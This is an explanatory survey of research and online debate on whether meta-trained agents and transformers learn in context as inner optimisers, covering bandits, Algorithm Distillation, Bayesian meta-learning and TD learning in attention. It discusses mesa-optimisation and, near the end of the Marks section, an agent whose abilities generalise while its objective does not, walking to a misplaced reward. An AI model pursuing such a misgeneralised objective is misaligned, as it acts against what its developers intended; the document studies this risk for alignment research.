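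Shah also thought that people who talked about the "likelihood" of mesa-optimisation were mixing up two claims. One is that a network's weights encode a search algorithm, for which he thought the paper was roughly zero evidence. The other is that a trained policy learns without further weight updates, which he could not imagine being false of any intelligent system. He thought it reasonable to describe the networks both as learning algorithms and as conditioning on observations, but he objected to the conclusions people drew from the phrase "learning algorithm".

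Before Shah commented, Hubinger, who had helped introduce the worry about mesa-optimisation, had told a colleague that the result was not really evidence for it. He also recalled that in 2019 he and his co-authors had stayed agnostic about whether any existing system was a mesa-optimiser, because it was hard to tell whether a system was really searching.

Shah's second premise needs more qualification than the first. When another commenter asked why anyone should expect reinforcement learning to find a nearly optimal policy, Shah replied that a guarantee exists only for problems small enough to solve with a table of values, and only with unlimited exploration. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and training often fails until researchers have tuned it heavily. His more careful version was that a policy in a published paper is probably good, because researchers would not have published a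 bad one. This version fits Wang and colleagues' picture-choice task well, since fewer than half of the training runs solved it. Theory describes how a successful run will turn out, but a developer still has to check whether a particular run has produced an agent that adapts.

In a further exchange in the thread, one commenter distinguished two things that can happen while an agent is running. In *task location*, the agent already knows what to do in a wide range of environments and only has to work out which one it is in. In *task learning*, it gains abilities it did not have before. The commenter classed bandits firmly as task location and thought that GPT-3, then the leading language model, was mostly doing the same. The two categories blur, because an agent may cope with a new situation that lies between familiar ones. The commenter added that an agent limited to task location could still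 surprise its developers if they misjudged how its abilities generalise.

### Scholl's reply

Scholl found it hard to believe that the result was as obvious as Shah claimed. All but one of the DeepMind authors had published on machine learning before, yet they presented the result as a discovery. *RL²*, by researchers who plainly knew the field, also described a similar network as a learning algorithm. Shah conceded that the DeepMind group's surprise counted against his claim that any reinforcement-learning researcher would have predicted the result, but he noted that they were writing for neuroscientists. He also pointed out that *RL²* did not claim to have found anything surprising.

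Scholl also questioned the narrow use of the word "search". He jokingly called himself a "search panpsychist", because many interesting things look like piles of thermostats from the wrong angle. He could not see how the agent in *RL²* could find its target in a maze quickly and reliably without doing something one could reasonably call searching. But this argument conflates two meanings of the word. A robot that keeps one hand on the wall searches many mazes successfully, in that it moves through them until it finds the exit, but it does not evaluate candidate plans internally, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of search requires. Shah replied that under Scholl's broad definition, any generally intelligent policy would be a mesa-optimiser. The probability of mesa-optimisation in such a system would then be about 1 from the start, and no experiment could raise it.

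Scholl's argument from the brain does not depend on the definition in the same way. If dopamine has trained the prefrontal cortex to be an inner learner, and people use it to search through plans, then at least one learning process has produced a learner that searches. This would be some reason to expect larger artificial networks to search too, even if the small ones in the experiments only follow rules. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a theory of the prefrontal cortex that is still a hypothesis, and the bandit experiments add little support for it.

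Nevan Wichers, another participant, proposed a rule that might explain the picture-choice results. The agent would have a 90 percent chance of choosing the picture that had brought the highest reward in the last ten steps, and would otherwise pick at random. The writer Gwern replied that such a rule is suboptimal and would need only one unit to track the winning picture, while researchers had found many units whose activity varied with the evidence. He thought the networks had learned a compact form of Bayesian inference. But such inference does not have to include a search either.

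### Training a transformer to imitate a learner

Shah's argument is about agents that were rewarded during training for doing well. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022) trained a transformer only to imitate, and it still improved through trial and error. The result attracted attention among alignment researchers, some of whom saw it as a working example of a mesa-optimiser.

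Laskin and colleagues first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks until it had learned the task, and saved every observation, action and reward. Each of these *learning histories* runs from clumsy first attempts to skilled final ones. The team collected 2,000 histories for its grid tasks and 4,000 for a three-dimensional maze.

They then trained a transformer to predict the source algorithm's next action from the part of the history that came before it. Training minimises the loss

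L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where θ stands for the transformer's weights, n for the task and t for the step. The action that the source algorithm took is aₜ, its current observation is oₜ, and hₜ₋₁ is the history up to that point. With five possible actions, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of log 5, about 1.61, at each step. If it gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Reward appears in this formula only as part of the history, and the model gets no credit for earning any.

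Imitation can still lead to improvement because the source algorithm gets better over each history. To predict the algorithm's next action well, the transformer has to infer how skilled the algorithm is at that point and what slightly more skilled behaviour would look like. Laskin and colleagues describe this as learning a *policy improvement operator*. It works only if the context is long enough for the improvement to show, so they trained on excerpts that spanned several episodes.

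In use, the transformer starts a new task with an empty context and frozen weights. Each action it takes goes into the context with the observation and reward. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. If the transformer has learned to continue histories in which an agent improves, its own performance should improve as well.

Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as a policy that conditions on a history long enough to span the source algorithm's learning updates. Under that definition, conditioning on observations is the same as running a learning algorithm once the history is long enough. Sceptics can accept that the transformer runs a learning algorithm in this sense and still ask how complicated the rule inside it is.

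### What the experiments found

Each of the main tasks hides something that the agent can discover only through reward.

| Task | What the agent sees | What is hidden | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | Its position on a 9 × 9 grid | A goal square | 1 for every step on the goal |
| Dark Room (Hard) | Its position on a 17 × 17 grid | A goal square | 1, once, for reaching the goal |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Its position on a 9 × 9 grid | A key square and a door square | 1 for the key, then 1 for the door |
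| Watermaze | Camera images of a 3D maze | A platform that can be anywhere | 1 for reaching the platform |

Dark Room has 81 possible goals, one for each square. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent starts in the centre. It can stay put or move one square left, right, up or down. The goal stays in the same place between episodes, so anything the agent finds out in one episode is useful in the next.

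The transformer improved with experience on all four tasks. Laskin and colleagues used an RL² agent trained on a billion steps as a rough upper limit. The transformer's final performance matched that agent's on the three grid tasks and came within 13 percent of it on Watermaze.

The most informative comparison was with *expert distillation*, which used the same transformer and equally long contexts but was trained only on the behaviour of agents that had already mastered their tasks. On both versions of Dark Room and on Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or got worse. On Key-to-Door it rose slightly, because the agent started each episode on a random square and sometimes landed next to the key. Laskin and colleagues concluded that a long context was not enough and that the data also had to show learning in progress. The expert data contained no exploration, so the model had not learned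 how to begin a task whose goal was unknown.

Another experiment started the context with part of a source algorithm's history on a new Dark Room task, taken from an early, middle or late stage of learning. Expert distillation roughly maintained the performance level of the history it was given. The transformer trained on full histories improved from every starting point until it was near-optimal, and did so faster when the starting policy was better.

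Laskin and colleagues also reported that the transformer needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm it had imitated. Part of this gain comes from how they recorded the training data. The source algorithm for the grid tasks pooled experience from 100 copies of the agent running in parallel, but the researchers saved each copy's history separately. A single copy's history shows rapid progress because it leaves out the other 99 copies that contributed to it. The gain also appeared with a source algorithm that ran only one copy, when the researchers kept only every tenth episode, so that the transformer imitated a learner that seemed to improve ten times as fast.

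The comparison also leaves out the experience used to train the transformer. In the single-copy experiment, the source algorithm had practised on 2,048 tasks for 2,000 episodes each, or about 4.1 million episodes. The transformer started each new task with the benefit of that experience and the source algorithm started with none, yet the source algorithm ended up slightly better in the main experiments. The saving in episodes is real for anyone who has many similar tasks to solve, but one would expect it from prior knowledge of the room, so it is little evidence of how the transformer learns.

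### Going back to the last rewarded square

The alignment researcher Sam Marks was at first shocked by the paper but unimpressed after a closer reading. He considered the training tasks extremely similar to one another and to the test tasks, and all of them very simple. He thought a short rule could account for the Dark Room results: if the context contains an episode that ended in reward, the agent goes to where it was at the end of that episode, and otherwise it wanders more or less at random.

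Marks's rule does very well in Dark Room. No square is more than eight moves from the centre, and the average distance to a goal is about four and a half, so an agent that knows the goal can spend about 16 of its 20 steps there. No policy can do better, so the rule could differ from the most sophisticated learning algorithm only in how it explores before the first success.

The agent doesn't need much memory either, because every successful episode puts a fresh record of the goal's location into the context before the old one drops out. Laskin and colleagues found that improvement first appeared once the context was about one episode long, and that nearly optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes. This agrees with their own account, but Marks's rule would need the same amount of context. Attention maps show the transformer drawing on several earlier episodes, which would be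 true under either explanation.

The gradual learning curves in the paper are averages over many runs, so they are compatible with such an abrupt rule. Suppose a wandering agent has a one-in-five chance of finding the goal in each episode and goes straight to it in every later episode. Each agent improves in a single jump, but the share of agents that have found the goal is 20 percent after one episode, 67 percent after five and 89 percent after ten, so the average rises smoothly. A continued rise on the two-armed bandit was a sign that the agent was adding up evidence, but in Dark Room an agent that remembers one fact produces the same kind of curve.

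Marks also had an explanation for expert distillation. An expert reaches the goal in every episode, so every training episode ends in reward, and a model trained on them has no chance to learn to behave differently after a failure. He guessed that the model picks a goal position it knows from training and keeps walking there, whether or not it gets a reward. This is compatible with what Laskin and colleagues say about exploration, but they and Marks disagree about what the successful model learned. Marks thought it mostly learned to act like an incompetent beginner until something worked.

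The experiment with partly filled contexts is harder to explain with the bare rule. Under that rule, the agent should go straight to the goal once the context contains a success, however poor the rest of the record is. Instead, the transformer improved gradually, at a rate that depended on the quality of the record. Averaging may account for some of this, since early records contain fewer successes. Marks had also allowed for corrections to his rule, such as acting less competently when the context looks like the work of a beginner. But with enough such corrections, the rule starts to resemble a rough copy of the source algorithm, which is close to what Laskin and colleagues claimed to have produced.

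### The harder tasks and Marks's test

Marks believed his objection applied equally to the paper's other experiments. For Key-to-Door, the rule has to be longer. The agent must remember two squares, visit them in the right order, and keep track of whether it already has the key, which nothing on the screen indicates. Because it starts at a random square, it can't replay the moves that worked last time. There are 6,561 combinations of key and door squares, and the transformer did almost perfectly on combinations that were mostly absent from its training data. But the individual squares were familiar, since with 2,000 histories each would have held the key about 25 times on average. The model therefore had to combine known places in new ways.

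Whether models improved within new tasks depended heavily on the number of training tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 combinations did not improve, those trained on 37 to 151 improved a little, and the best models had seen 1,212 or 2,424. So even if the rule is simple, the transformer learns it only when the training data are too varied to memorise.

One commenter on Marks's post thought Watermaze looked like a more serious challenge. The agent there receives images instead of coordinates and has to recognise places from patterns on the walls. Returning to where the reward was is still a good strategy, but it requires visual navigation. Marks replied that the paper was unclear about its context lengths and that the goal, as in the other tasks, never moved between episodes.

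A bandit experiment in the paper, with ten arms and 100 pulls, tested a change in conditions. Rewards were concentrated on the odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in training, and on the even-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in testing. The transformer, which had learned by imitating UCB, did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² failed to adapt. A plausible reason is that an agent trained on reward benefits from favouring odd arms, whereas UCB treats all arms alike and so does a model that copies it. This is good evidence that imitation can pass on a strategy more general than the training tasks required. But the even arms had sometimes been the good ones in training too, so the test made a familiar situation more common rather than introducing a new one.

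Marks said that if a model trained only on Dark Room could learn in context to do a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes, he would consider it strong evidence of a mesa-optimiser with a fairly general reinforcement-learning algorithm. The Key-to-Door result does not meet this standard, because that model had trained on Key-to-Door histories.

The test is a good measure of how general an agent's learning is, but a weaker measure of whether the agent searches. A chess program searches thousands of positions but cannot play draughts, so a narrow learner might still be an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Passing would rule out the rule about rewarded squares, but an agent following a broader set of fixed rules might also pass.

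Another reader found the result unsurprising for a different reason. He argued that a model that can imitate many kinds of agent should be able to imitate a mediocre learner, so success would not have changed his mind. A second accepted that Marks's explanation might be right but expected later work to extend the method to less limited tasks. A third noted that the model improved faster than its source, and asked why a model trained to copy whole histories was so poor at copying the bad parts. The commenter suggested that copying the last good run might be so easy to learn that the model does it at the expense of other patterns, which would support Marks.

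### Later work on data and stability

Later papers describe Algorithm Distillation as resource-intensive and unreliable, whereas a method that reliably produced general learners should by now be a routine way of making them. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, note that collecting the histories can require training thousands of separate reinforcement-learning agents. The ability to learn in context is also hard to predict from the training loss, and it can fade as training continues, when the model goes back to relying on what is stored in its weights. Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, name the large sets of training trajectories and the large transformers as the main obstacles to learning policies in context.

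Zisman and colleagues measured how much trial and error it took to find good training settings. They trained models on 60 Dark Room goals with 1,000 histories, choosing the settings at random. The original method needed more than 400 attempts to find the best settings, while their modified transformer needed just over 20. On Key-to-Door, the modified transformer also learned from up to 27 times less data. Neither version generalised from only ten Dark Room goals.

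Zisman and colleagues replaced one of the transformer's layers with a built-in mechanism that finds earlier points in the history where the same short pattern occurred and passes on information only from those points. In some versions, it looks for earlier visits to the same state. This is relevant to Marks's argument because an agent would need just this kind of lookup to return to a rewarded square. The large improvement from the change suggests that lookup accounts for a large part of what these agents have to learn, but it can't show that lookup is all they learn, since the rest of the transformer still trains in the usual way.

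The training data also doesn't have to show an agent learning. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues train a transformer to predict the best action directly. Zisman and colleagues say this approach can use records of expert behaviour as long as the correct action for each state is also available. Expert distillation failed in Laskin and colleagues' experiments, so the extra labels evidently make a difference. From them, the model learns which action the evidence supports, which is closer to conditioning on observations than to copying a learner's progress.

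### What the sceptical argument leaves in place

The sceptics have the stronger argument about what these experiments show, although Marks's rule is a conjecture about the transformer, and he did not test it by examining a transformer's internals.

None of this makes the agent's behaviour more predictable. Shah thinks an intelligent policy must learn as it runs, so he expects more change during use than someone who regards inner learners as a rare accident. He also regretted that the alignment forum treated mesa-optimisers separately from a problem he considered closely related, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. That problem can arise without any search. An agent that follows Marks's rule will walk to whichever square last gave it a reward. If someone has put the reward in the wrong place, the agent will go there in every later episode,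 even though its weights are the same ones that passed its tests.

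## The case that it is Bayesian inference fixed in advance by training

A third view holds that training an agent with memory on many tasks pushes it towards Bayesian inference. On this view, the agent acts as if it started by giving each possible task a probability equal to that task's frequency in training, then updated those probabilities after each observation. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019), a DeepMind report, sets out the mathematics. If this view is right, a developer who knows the training tasks can work out how the agent will adapt before anyone uses it.

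### An average over possible tasks

The central formula gives the probability of each action after a given history:

P(a | history) = ∫ P(a | ψ, history) P(ψ | history) dψ.

The symbol ψ (psi) stands for everything that differs between tasks and that the agent cannot see. In the two-armed bandit from the first section, ψ has only two values, "A is the good arm" and "B is the good arm", so the integral is a sum of two terms. P(ψ | history) is the *posterior*, the probability of each task given what has happened so far. It starts as the *prior*, the share of training episodes in which the task was ψ, and Bayes' rule updates it. P(a | ψ, history) is the probability that an expert who knew the task would choose action a at this point. The formula averages these probabilities over all tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability.

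After one win on A, the posterior probability that A is the good arm is 0.8. An expert who knew which arm was good would always pull it, so the formula gives A a probability of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8.

When the agent updates its posterior, it should treat only the environment's responses as evidence. An expert's decision to pull arm A would show that A is good, but the agent's own decision shows nothing about A, because the agent chose without knowing which arm was good.

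### Why minimising the average loss leads there

Take 1,000 training episodes that opened with a win on A. In about 800 of them A is the good arm, and in about 200 it is B. The network receives the same input in all 1,000, so it has to give the same output. Suppose that the trainers score this output against the expert's next action with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | history), and that the network gives A a probability of q. Its average loss is

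−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

The average loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5. It rises to 0.93 at q = 0.99, because high confidence in A produces a large loss in the 200 episodes where B is the good arm. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when q = 0.8, the value from the formula.

The same holds for any history and any number of tasks. The average loss after a given history is the entropy of the expert's choices given that history, which no network can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture in the formula and the network's output. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs the mixture.

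This works without programming Bayes' rule into the network, because the proportions of the different tasks among training episodes that share a history are already the posterior, and training fits the network's output to them. Researchers call the result *amortised* Bayesian inference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains "amortised" as meaning that the model learns a computationally demanding inference rule once, during training, and reuses it afterwards. The same argument applies to prediction, with the next observation in place of the expert's action.

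In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) proved a version of this result for transformers that learn by imitation, assuming the transformer can represent the right answer. The trained model reproduces the expert's average choice given the history, with an error that depends on the model's capacity and on how much the expert differs from the algorithm that collected the data.

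Their framework also clarifies what a model learns from Algorithm Distillation. The source algorithm has no access to the task ψ, so P(a | ψ, history) is the same for every ψ, and averaging over tasks gives back the source algorithm. This fits the finding that a transformer trained to imitate UCB still worked when the good arms moved from mostly odd to mostly even positions. Lee and colleagues instead take the labels from an expert with access to the task, so the model has to learn a true mixture over tasks.

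### Agents trained on reward

An agent trained on reward should not follow the mixture. Pulling A with probability 0.8 after one win is a form of Thompson sampling, and its expected reward on the next pull is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61. Pulling A with certainty would raise that to 0.68. Over ten pulls, the expected total is about 7.0 for following the mixture and 7.2 for the best policy.

Ortega and colleagues therefore treat reward-trained agents separately. For these agents the average over tasks applies to the predicted reward, and the agent then takes the best action. Writing h for the history, r for the reward and γ for the discount on later rewards, the value of an action is

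Q(a | h) = Σᵣ P(r | a, h) [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(a′ | h, a, r) ].

P(r | a, h) is the probability of reward r, averaged over the possible tasks and weighted by the posterior. The expression in brackets adds the value of acting optimally once the history includes the new result. The Bayes-optimal policy chooses the action with the highest Q. Information has value in this formula without an exploration bonus, because a result that identifies the task raises the value of every later choice. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) likewise describes the balance between exploring and exploiting as an automatic consequence of the training objective. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, the network gave up reward to pull an informative arm, as this formula requires.

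### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

All this describes a perfectly trained agent. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined how close real networks come to that ideal. Mikulik had earlier argued with Hubinger about whether training must produce inner learners.

The team chose 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation in a series, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias, rolls of a three-sided die, or draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the hidden quantity changed from episode to episode. If a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the exact probability of heads on the next flip, after h heads in n flips, is (h +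 1) / (n + 2). The Bayesian predictor therefore needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails.

For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks from different random starting weights and tested them on 500 episodes. On the prediction tasks, they summed the divergence between each network's predictions and the exact ones over the 20 steps. On the bandits, they compared total rewards, because several policies can be optimal. They describe the trained networks as "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal agents. The ten networks differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. In the examples they show, networks trained on 20-step episodes still followed the exact solution when run for 30 steps.

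The researchers then compared the internal states of the network and the Bayesian agent. One system *simulates* another if there is a translation between their states under which both make the same state transitions and give the same outputs. The researchers fed identical histories to both and reduced the network's state from 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits to between two and four. After training, this summary retained 88 to 97 percent of the variation. A second small network learned to translate between the summary and the Bayesian agent's tallies. They tested the translation on 500 new episodes by placing the translated state into the other agent and checking whether the outputs matched.

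The translation worked well from the trained network to the Bayesian agent, but not always in reverse. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because the networks keep distinctions they do not need. For example, the Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may store the two sequences differently because training does not penalise this.

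Success in the first direction adds only limited evidence to the behavioural result, because the states of untrained networks often translated into the Bayesian tallies about as well as those of trained ones. A large random network probably gives almost every history its own internal state, from which a translator can recover the tallies. If the trained network's outputs also match the Bayesian agent's, the Bayesian agent must reproduce them from the translated state. The reverse test is more demanding because the network has to work from the Bayesian tallies alone. Its results were mixed, so it remains unclear how closely the internal computation resembles Bayes' rule. The method may account for some of the failures, since it set the rest of the network's state to average values.

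It is uncertain how far this result applies to harder tasks. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) recommended acceptance but thought that tasks with exact solutions seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance. Another reviewer observed that most of the tasks involved prediction rather than action. Mikulik and colleagues say their result requires that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training converges to it. When they replaced the recurrent memory with a fixed window of recent steps, short windows badly impaired performance. Longer windows restored performance almost fully on some tasks but left a gap on others.

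Convergence can also fail on small problems. In *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* (2020), recurrent networks did better than Thompson sampling but worse than the Gittins index on a bandit for which the index is Bayes-optimal. Another bandit in the paper had two possible versions, and pulling the first arm would easily have shown which one the agent faced. The networks learned the part of the prior that said only the second or third arm could be the best. But they ignored the other arms, so they missed the better strategy of using the first arm to identify the version.

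Results from transformers offer some further support. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer's predictions on regression problems with those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, and finds almost no difference after three or four examples. These problems again have a known answer, and the model only makes predictions and doesn't take actions.

### What designers could learn from the training tasks

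If training builds a prior into the weights, designers can shape how an agent learns by choosing its training tasks. They can also anticipate its mistakes, such as those that Wang and colleagues' networks made on bandits with independent arms after training on bandits with mirrored arms. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes both the strength and the fragility of in-context learning to the assumptions a model absorbs from its training data, which make it efficient on familiar families of tasks.

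Mikulik and colleagues also hope that if researchers could sort agents into classes that compute the same thing, they could study one agent and safely apply the findings to the rest of its class. Agents trained separately on the same tasks would be natural candidates for such a class.

This account is hard to apply because designers rarely know the prior in a usable form. Someone who trains an agent on bandits can write the prior in one line, but nobody can do this for a language model trained on a large part of the internet and then on a mixture of software tasks. Mikulik and colleagues present the training method as a way to approximate Bayes-optimal agents even where no tractable model of the tasks exists. Without such a model, however, researchers cannot predict the agent's behaviour by an independent calculation.

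The effective prior may also depend on how long training lasts. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses models trained on documents drawn from a fixed number of topics. With few topics, the model only memorises them. Above a threshold number of topics, the model first develops a general ability to learn from context, which lasts for a while before a solution specialised to the training topics replaces it. Two models with the same training data could therefore adapt differently to a new topic if one trained for longer.

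### The counter on arms it was not trained for

Even a perfectly known prior determines the right answer only for the tasks it includes. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate, provided the training distribution gave that task some weight. The counter policy from the two-armed bandit, which is optimal for arms with mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, shows what can happen when the training distribution gave the task no weight.

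Suppose that in use A pays with probability 0.3 and B with 0.1. When the agent pulls A, the counter rises by one with probability 0.3 and falls by one with probability 0.7, an average change of −0.4. When it pulls B, a loss counts in favour of A and a win against it, so the average change is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The agent pulls A when the counter is positive, which pushes the counter down, and B when it is negative, which pushes the counter up. The counter keeps returning to zero, and its average change per pull must be zero in the long run. If f is the fraction of pulls on A, then

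f × (−0.4) + (1 − f) × 0.8 = 0,

which gives f = 2/3. However long it plays, the agent spends a third of its pulls on the worse arm. It earns 0.233 per pull, compared with 0.2 for random choice and 0.3 for always pulling A. Both arms usually fail, and for this agent each failure is a reason to try the other one.

Economists have studied Bayesian learners with wrong models of this sort. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that a learner's actions may never settle even if their frequencies do. Under certain conditions, the frequencies then converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the learner acts on the beliefs that best fit the results of its own actions. In the bandit, the equilibrium frequencies are two thirds and one third, because both of the agent's hypotheses then fit its results equally well.

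Now suppose A gives a reward with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.7. Pulling A raises the counter by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and pulling B lowers it by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Whichever arm the agent is pulling, the results tend to confirm its choice, so it eventually stays with one arm for good.

To find out how often this is the worse arm, start with the counter at zero, where the agent picks an arm at random. The counter goes to +1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 and to −1 with probability 0.4. A counter that moves one way with probability p and the other way with a smaller probability 1 − p has a chance of (1 − p)/p of ever coming back a step. From +1 the chance of returning to zero is therefore 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and from −1 it is 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. The agent leaves zero for ever on A's side with probability 0.6 × 8/9 = 0.533, and on B's side with probability 0.4 × 4/7 = 0.229.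 Otherwise it returns to zero and the situation repeats. The share of runs that end on the worse arm is

0.229 / (0.229 + 0.533) = 0.30.

In those runs the agent also becomes very confident that B is the good arm. After 100 pulls of B, the counter is typically around −40, which puts the agent's odds at 4^40 to 1, or more than a trillion trillion to one.

| Payout of A and B | Average change when pulling A | Average change when pulling B | What happens in the long run |
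|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | Settles on A |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Settles on A, more slowly |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | −0.4 | +0.8 | Pulls B a third of the time |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | +0.8 | −0.4 | Settles on B in 30 percent of runs |

The pair 0.6 and 0.4 was also missing from the training tasks, but the counter still ends up on the better arm, as it always does when one arm gives a reward more than half of the time and the other less than half. A task outside the prior therefore doesn't necessarily cause failure, and a tester who tried only such pairs would find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a network on arms with reward probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, then tested it on the easier pair 0.9 and 0.1 and the harder pair 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that followed the counter would eventually find the better arm in both tests.

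A real network need not follow the counter outside its training tasks. Training corrects a mistake in proportion to how often the history leading to it occurs, and some histories that are rare in training are common on other arms. If all ten pulls in an episode lose, the counter policy loses once on each arm in every pair of pulls, which returns the counter to zero. On the training arms, a pair of losses has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so five pairs in a row occur in about one episode in 10,000. On arms that pay 0.3 and 0.1, a pair has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and five in a row occur in about one episode in ten. The network's behavior late in such an episode hardly affected its training score, and training did not constrain its behavior after the tenth pull, so it might do better or worse than the counter.

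Perfect training would not make the agent more cautious either, unless designers trained specifically for caution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, whereas people tend to avoid choices whose odds they don't know. The agent facing the arms that pay 0.9 and 0.7 has only two hypotheses and cannot conclude that both are false. The paper proposes changes to the training procedure and reports that, in simple decision experiments, agents trained this way became sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

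### From averaging over tasks to planning

In a footnote to Conjecture's post on learned optimisation, Lee Sharkey uses the mixture formula to argue that an agent under pressure to approximate it may learn to plan. No agent in a rich environment can consider every possible world, and perhaps the easiest way to approximate an average over them is to sample. The agent would pick a few worlds that are likely given its history and work out the best action for each, which generally means predicting the results of different actions. It would then choose the action that does best across the sampled worlds, giving more weight to the likelier ones. This agent would be searching in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

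Sharkey writes about agents trained on reward, but he uses the formula for imitating an expert. To match an expert's choices, an agent needs only to sample one world from the posterior and do what is best there, since its actions will then have exactly the right frequencies. Weighing several worlds against each other is needed only when the agent is trained on reward. The formula for that case, which gives Q, helps Sharkey's argument because it resembles planning more closely, as it involves comparing actions and accounting for later choices.

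An agent can satisfy either formula without carrying out the steps in it. Sharkey grants that an agent might learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral in parallel. The bandit counter does this exactly. The Bayes-optimal bandit player in Mikulik and colleagues' study did not plan during play either. Computing Q directly from its formula is intractable, so the researchers calculated a table of Gittins indices in advance, and the player only kept its tallies and looked up which arm to pull. Training could similarly complete the most demanding part of the computation before the agent meets its first task.

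On the two-armed bandit, sampling would lose reward. With the counter at +1, an agent that draws three worlds and follows the majority pulls A with probability 0.896, whereas the counter policy always pulls it. Training that rewards good choices should therefore produce the counter policy. The case for sampling is better when no short summary of the history is enough and there are too many situations to store an answer for each. A software agent in an unfamiliar codebase, for example, cannot have a stored answer for every combination of faults, and going through a few likely causes may be the best it can do. Sharkey's argument is therefore most plausible for tasks where nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy.

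## Which algorithms have been found inside these networks

Networks that work quite differently can choose the same actions on a simple task, so distinguishing the three views requires evidence from inside the network.

Some researchers write down weights that would make a transformer run a given learning algorithm, which proves that such weights exist. Others prove or observe that training arrives at them. A third group works out what a trained network does by reading and altering its activations. A proof that suitable weights exist is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence about real agents, because a large network can represent many algorithms and training may find none of them. Most of the proofs concern temporal-difference learning.

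### Learning a prediction from a later prediction

For a fixed policy, the *value* of a state is the expected total of future rewards from that state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Estimating values is called *policy evaluation*. The most direct way, the Monte Carlo method, is to run the policy from the state many times and average the discounted totals.

Temporal-difference learning, or TD, does not wait for the outcome. Suppose a driver expects to be home in 30 minutes. After ten minutes she reaches a junction from which the drive usually takes another 25. She can revise her first estimate to 35 minutes immediately, before she knows when she will arrive. In the same way, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward R can compare its old estimate v(s) with the better-informed estimate R + γ v(s′). The difference,

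δ = R + γ v(s′) − v(s),

is the *TD error*, and the agent shifts v(s) in its direction.

When there are many states, the agent describes each one by a list of numbers, its features φ, and estimates the value as a weighted sum w · φ. A batch version of TD goes through all the recorded transitions and adds up the corrections:

w ← w + Σ (R + γ w · φ′ − w · φ) φ.

The bracket contains the TD error, and multiplying it by φ applies the correction to the features that were present. The numbers in w belong to the value estimate and are separate from the neural network's weights, which stay fixed throughout.

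Suppose an agent always moves from state X to state Y with a reward of 0, and from Y back to X with a reward of 1. If γ is 0.5 and the features are (1, 0) for X and (0, 1) for Y, then w lists the two values. The true values satisfy v(X) = 0.5 v(Y) and v(Y) = 1 + 0.5 v(X), which gives 2/3 for X and 4/3 for Y.

The example starts with w = (0, 0) and a record that contains each transition once. The TD error is 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 for the move from X and 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 1 for the move from Y, so the first update gives w = (0, 1). In the second update, the error is 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5 for the move from X and 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 0 for the move from Y, which gives w = (0.5, 1). The reward at Y affects the estimate for X only in the second update, through the estimate for Y.

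### How one layer of attention performs one update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer can carry out these updates while it processes its context. For each position in the input, an attention layer scores every other position and adds up their contents, weighted by the scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to one. The proof uses *linear attention*, which skips this step and is easier to analyse.

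The context has one column for each recorded transition, containing φ, γφ′ and R. A last column contains the features of the state whose value the network has to estimate, with zeros below them. With the right weights, the layer changes only the bottom entry of each column, the slot that held the reward. The new entry in column j is

slotⱼ + Σᵢ slotᵢ φᵢ · (γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ),

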